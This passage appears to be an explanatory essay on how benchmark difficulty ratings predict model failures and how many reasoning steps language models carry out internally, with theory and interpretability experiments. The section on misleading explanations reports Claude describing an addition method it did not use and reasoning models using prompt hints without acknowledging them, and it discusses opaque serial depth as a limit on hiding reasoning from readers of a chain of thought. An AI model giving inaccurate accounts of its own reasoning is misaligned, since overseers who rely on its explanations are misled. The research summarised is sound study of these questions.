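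A much simpler method also did fairly well. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and that single rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks. Its improvement over chance was about two-thirds that of the full set of ratings. The main benefit of the 18 scales may therefore be that they help explain why a model fails.

Atypicality, volume and guessability alone scored 0.74. The researchers take this as a sign that benchmark questions are often easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the ability they are supposed to test. But removing all three from the full set lowered its score only from 0.84 to 0.83. Long or unusual questions also tend to demand more on the other scales, so it is hard to tell which of these features causes the failures.

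In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor argues that benchmark scores cannot support claims about a model's general ability, because of both the faults of particular benchmarks and the limits of benchmarking itself. The prediction results support him on average scores, which don't help predict which questions a model will get right. But they also show that detailed results from some benchmarks generalize to others once researchers know what the questions demand. This is still far from showing that they generalize to ordinary work.

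### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

Zhou and colleagues set the levels using judgement and education statistics, not by testing people on the questions. One of their examples fits the rule of thumb badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only about one person in a thousand should be able to answer a level 4 question, but most five-year-olds can answer this one.

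Another problem is that GPT-4o, the rater, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. It might give high ratings to questions that it finds hard. Zhou and colleagues have a fairly convincing reply. When another model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rating, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, and the predictions were about as accurate overall. The two programs that used no ratings were also most accurate for GPT-4o.

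Language models used as raters might still all make some of the same mistakes. In the problem about trucks and flagstones, for example, a model that overlooked the need to keep the stones whole would rate the question as requiring only simple arithmetic.

The more basic objection is that tasks that are demanding for people may not be demanding for machines. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the method assumes that a moderate number of basic abilities underlie all cognitive tasks, and that humans, animals and machines may have them to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues don't treat human ratings as the correct answer, and argue that predicting success is another way to justify the scales.

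The evidence for this is good but uneven. For 17 of the 18 scales, models succeed less often as the rating rises, among questions where no other scale is rated higher, though for some scales the relationship is weak. The exception is spatial and physical reasoning, for which the researchers had few demanding questions. The ratings also predict reasoning models' results on new benchmarks less well than they predict GPT-4o's. The researchers attribute this mainly to having too few very hard questions and to missing some combinations of demands. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models fail for reasons less related to what people find hard. Testing them on harder and more varied questions would help decide between these explanations.

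### Were the tasks easier than they looked?

People often call a task shallow only after a machine has succeeded at it, but GPT-4o rated these questions without seeing the models' results. Its low ratings for the GRE and GMAT questions are therefore separate evidence that a high score on them does not require much deep thinking. A question with high ratings can also fit the easier-task explanation if its highest ratings are for knowledge that a model has already learned from its training text.

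The ratings are less useful for telling whether a question needs a new idea. The closest scale, learning and abstraction, covers forming new concepts and drawing analogies. In these benchmarks, its ratings correlate strongly with those for logical reasoning, so the data can hardly separate questions that need a new idea from those that need many familiar steps.

The study also leaves out MMLU and GSM8K, two of the most surprising cases, because Zhou and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's standard already scored 75% or more. They tested no model released after January 2025, and have proposed a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10 to keep up with stronger models. The existing rubrics would be enough for the old benchmarks, though. If GPT-4o rated the MMLU questions and most turned out to demand a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, that would be good evidence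 for the easier-task explanation of the scores that surprised forecasters in 2022.

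## How many reasoning steps a model carries out internally

Zhou and colleagues' ratings estimate how much reasoning a question demands, but not how much a model does to answer it. Researchers have studied how much models do by working out what a model's network can compute, and by altering its internal activity to see which steps it goes through. The best models they have tested can take two or sometimes three steps, each building on the last, before writing anything. For long calculations, models need to write out intermediate steps in a chain of thought.

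### Why writing helps

Nearly all language models use a type of network called a transformer, which processes text in layers. At each token, a layer combines information from that position and earlier ones, then passes the result to the next layer. The number of layers is fixed, so a model with 80 layers performs 80 operations in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question is. Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but it never passes results back to a lower layer.

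A model can get around this limit by writing text before it answers, because its output is fed back in as input. A result from the top layer at one token can then enter the bottom layer at the next. If the 80-layer model first writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 80,000 operations in sequence.

In one example task, five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and each move swaps two pairs. Swapping the first cup with the second and the third with the fourth gives BADCE. Swapping the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth then gives BDAEC. A model that writes down the new order after every move only has to work out one move at a time, while a model that answers immediately has to work out all the moves within its layers.

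Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing more. In this table, *n* is the length of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that many processors could solve together in a fixed number of rounds |
| About log *n* | Little more |
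| About *n* | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About *n*² | Find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

The claim that a model must write out steps to solve the cups problem depends on an unproven conjecture that most computer scientists believe. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes this limit on models to the design that lets developers train transformers on so much text, because a network that does nearly everything in parallel can carry out few steps in sequence.

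The limit matters less for short inputs. To follow eight moves, a network can combine moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, at the same time, do the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. It then combines the results in pairs, finishing in three rounds instead of eight. Even 1,024 moves take only ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that 32 layers are enough to track a process like this over 107 symbols, and that 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Their proof establishes that suitable connections exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

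In practice, small networks do have too few layers to solve long problems without writing down steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, most with four layers, on problems like the five cups with 8 to 128 moves. Networks that wrote down every intermediate arrangement solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased these arrangements before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60 for the five-cup version. Networks trained to answer immediately could follow short sequences but failed on long ones, and extra layers only increased the length at which they failed.

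He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop may overstate how much the problems require written reasoning, since the models were trained to answer after a chain of thought and rarely without one. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. The order of the sentences could still have mattered while the model was writing them. Once the reasoning was finished, the model could pick the answer out of the shuffled sentences.

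### Changing a step inside the model

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular concepts, traced how the patterns influenced one another, and then altered some of them to check their findings. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* gives a simple example in which the researchers replaced the pattern for "antonym" with the one for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

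The best-known example is the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model identified the state first and used it to find the capital, rather than simply relying on how often Dallas and Austin appear in the same texts. The researchers found a pattern for Texas in the model's intermediate steps, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

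The model also planned rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", the pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the next line. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

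These examples show what the model can do internally but not how often. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of the computation.

### A larger set of two-step questions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a different method on newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction of internal activity that made the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts. They could then see which unspoken words were active and swap one for another.

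Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was active inside the model, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

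The model was probably using the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the animal swaps had worked only because the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at about the same depth.

Opus 4.5 could also do two intermediate calculations in order, the second depending on the first, without writing anything before it answered. When it was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its most active number was 21 about 71% of the way through its layers, and 42 slightly later. The answer, 49, became the most active only in the final layers.

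Gurnee and colleagues then blocked the ten most active word patterns at each position in Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally. At the strongest setting, it got almost none of the two-step questions right, but its MMLU score hardly changed. This suggests that a model can answer most MMLU questions without the kind of internal reasoning that the two-step questions need, which supports the easier-task explanation. The evidence is indirect, since Sonnet 4.5 is far stronger than the models that surprised forecasters in 2022 and may answer the questions differently. The blocking could also have missed some reasoning, because the method detects only concepts that a single token can name and worked poorly for small numbers.

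Blocking the patterns lowered GSM8K scores much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the theory, since a model that has written down an intermediate result no longer has to hold it internally.

### How far models get without writing

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured how many facts models can chain together when they have to answer immediately. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

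| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The Gemini scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. He used a workaround to suppress it and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning, but Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without the response showing it.

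These results also contradict Leo Gao's suggestion in January 2023 that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. His test question was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. On new questions that also required adding two facts, they scored 86% and 89%. Adding two facts is easier than chaining them because the model can look up both at the same time.

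Some of the difficulty with longer chains comes from recalling facts. When Greenblatt included tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The model therefore had enough layers for four simple lookups, but not for four steps that each required recalling an obscure fact.

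Meaningless text can also help. The Opus 4 and Gemini scores in the table come from prompts that included the numbers 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Without those numbers, Gemini scored 18% on three-step questions instead of 34%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what happens during such filler in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, the first fact was active at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both facts were still present but the sum was missing.

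The researchers also copied the internal activity at the dots from one question into another. In a test with 100 dots and questions that required one fact, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer usually became much more likely even when the model did not give it. The model therefore did some of its computation at the dots. The dots gave it more positions at which to compute in parallel but no extra layers, and the activity looked more like an ordinary immediate answer spread over many positions than like a written solution.

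None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so the present limit may be higher.

### Special cases and misleading explanations

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without carrying out both steps. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name so often near "United States" that it can answer without working out the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

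Models do worse with invented facts, which rule out such shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to models including GPT-4o. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that models couldn't combine two facts they knew when the second step fell outside what training had covered.

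A general method for combining facts would depend less on which facts they were. The failures may occur because the model stores each fact in particular layers. If it finishes the first step too late, it may already have passed the layers that hold the second fact. Brauer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this idea, in which researchers copied activity from later layers into earlier ones and fixed up to 66% of the wrong answers.

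Claude's addition also relied partly on a rule for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Rules like this work for any numbers with the right endings, but many such rules together may not handle long calculations as well as a general procedure would.

The model's description of carrying the 1 did not match the computation that the researchers had traced. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the 2025 research, describes a calculation in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps leading to it. In other studies that Brauer and colleagues summarise, reasoning models often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and they acknowledged some kinds of hint less than 20% of the time. Judgements based on reading a model's working, such as the mathematicians' comments on o3-mini, therefore need some independent check.

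A model may need a chain of thought to complete a task even if the text doesn't truthfully describe its reasoning. It can use a hint in a single pass without mentioning it, but if a calculation is too long for one pass, the intermediate results have to go through the text in some form. How much a model can leave out depends on how many operations it can perform in a row without producing readable text, a quantity called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a way to measure it, partly because new designs could increase it. For example, a network that ran its layers repeatedly before each token could do much longer calculations without writing them down.

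### Steps and new ideas

The theory shows that writing makes long calculations possible, but it doesn't guarantee that models will do them reliably. On Apple's puzzles, accuracy dropped to zero beyond a certain length even though the models could write out their steps.

The theory also explains little about new ideas. The solution to the domino puzzle takes two lines, so the difficulty of finding it doesn't come from a shortage of layers. In the experiments on internal steps, the intermediate concepts, such as Texas, spiders and the number 21, were ones the model already knew and the researchers knew to look for. Gurnee and colleagues' method can only find concepts that already have a word, so a new idea might show up as a mixture of familiar words or not at all. The length of a chain of thought also doesn't show whether a model had a new idea, because the model could use the same number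 of steps to try hundreds of known methods or to develop a new one.
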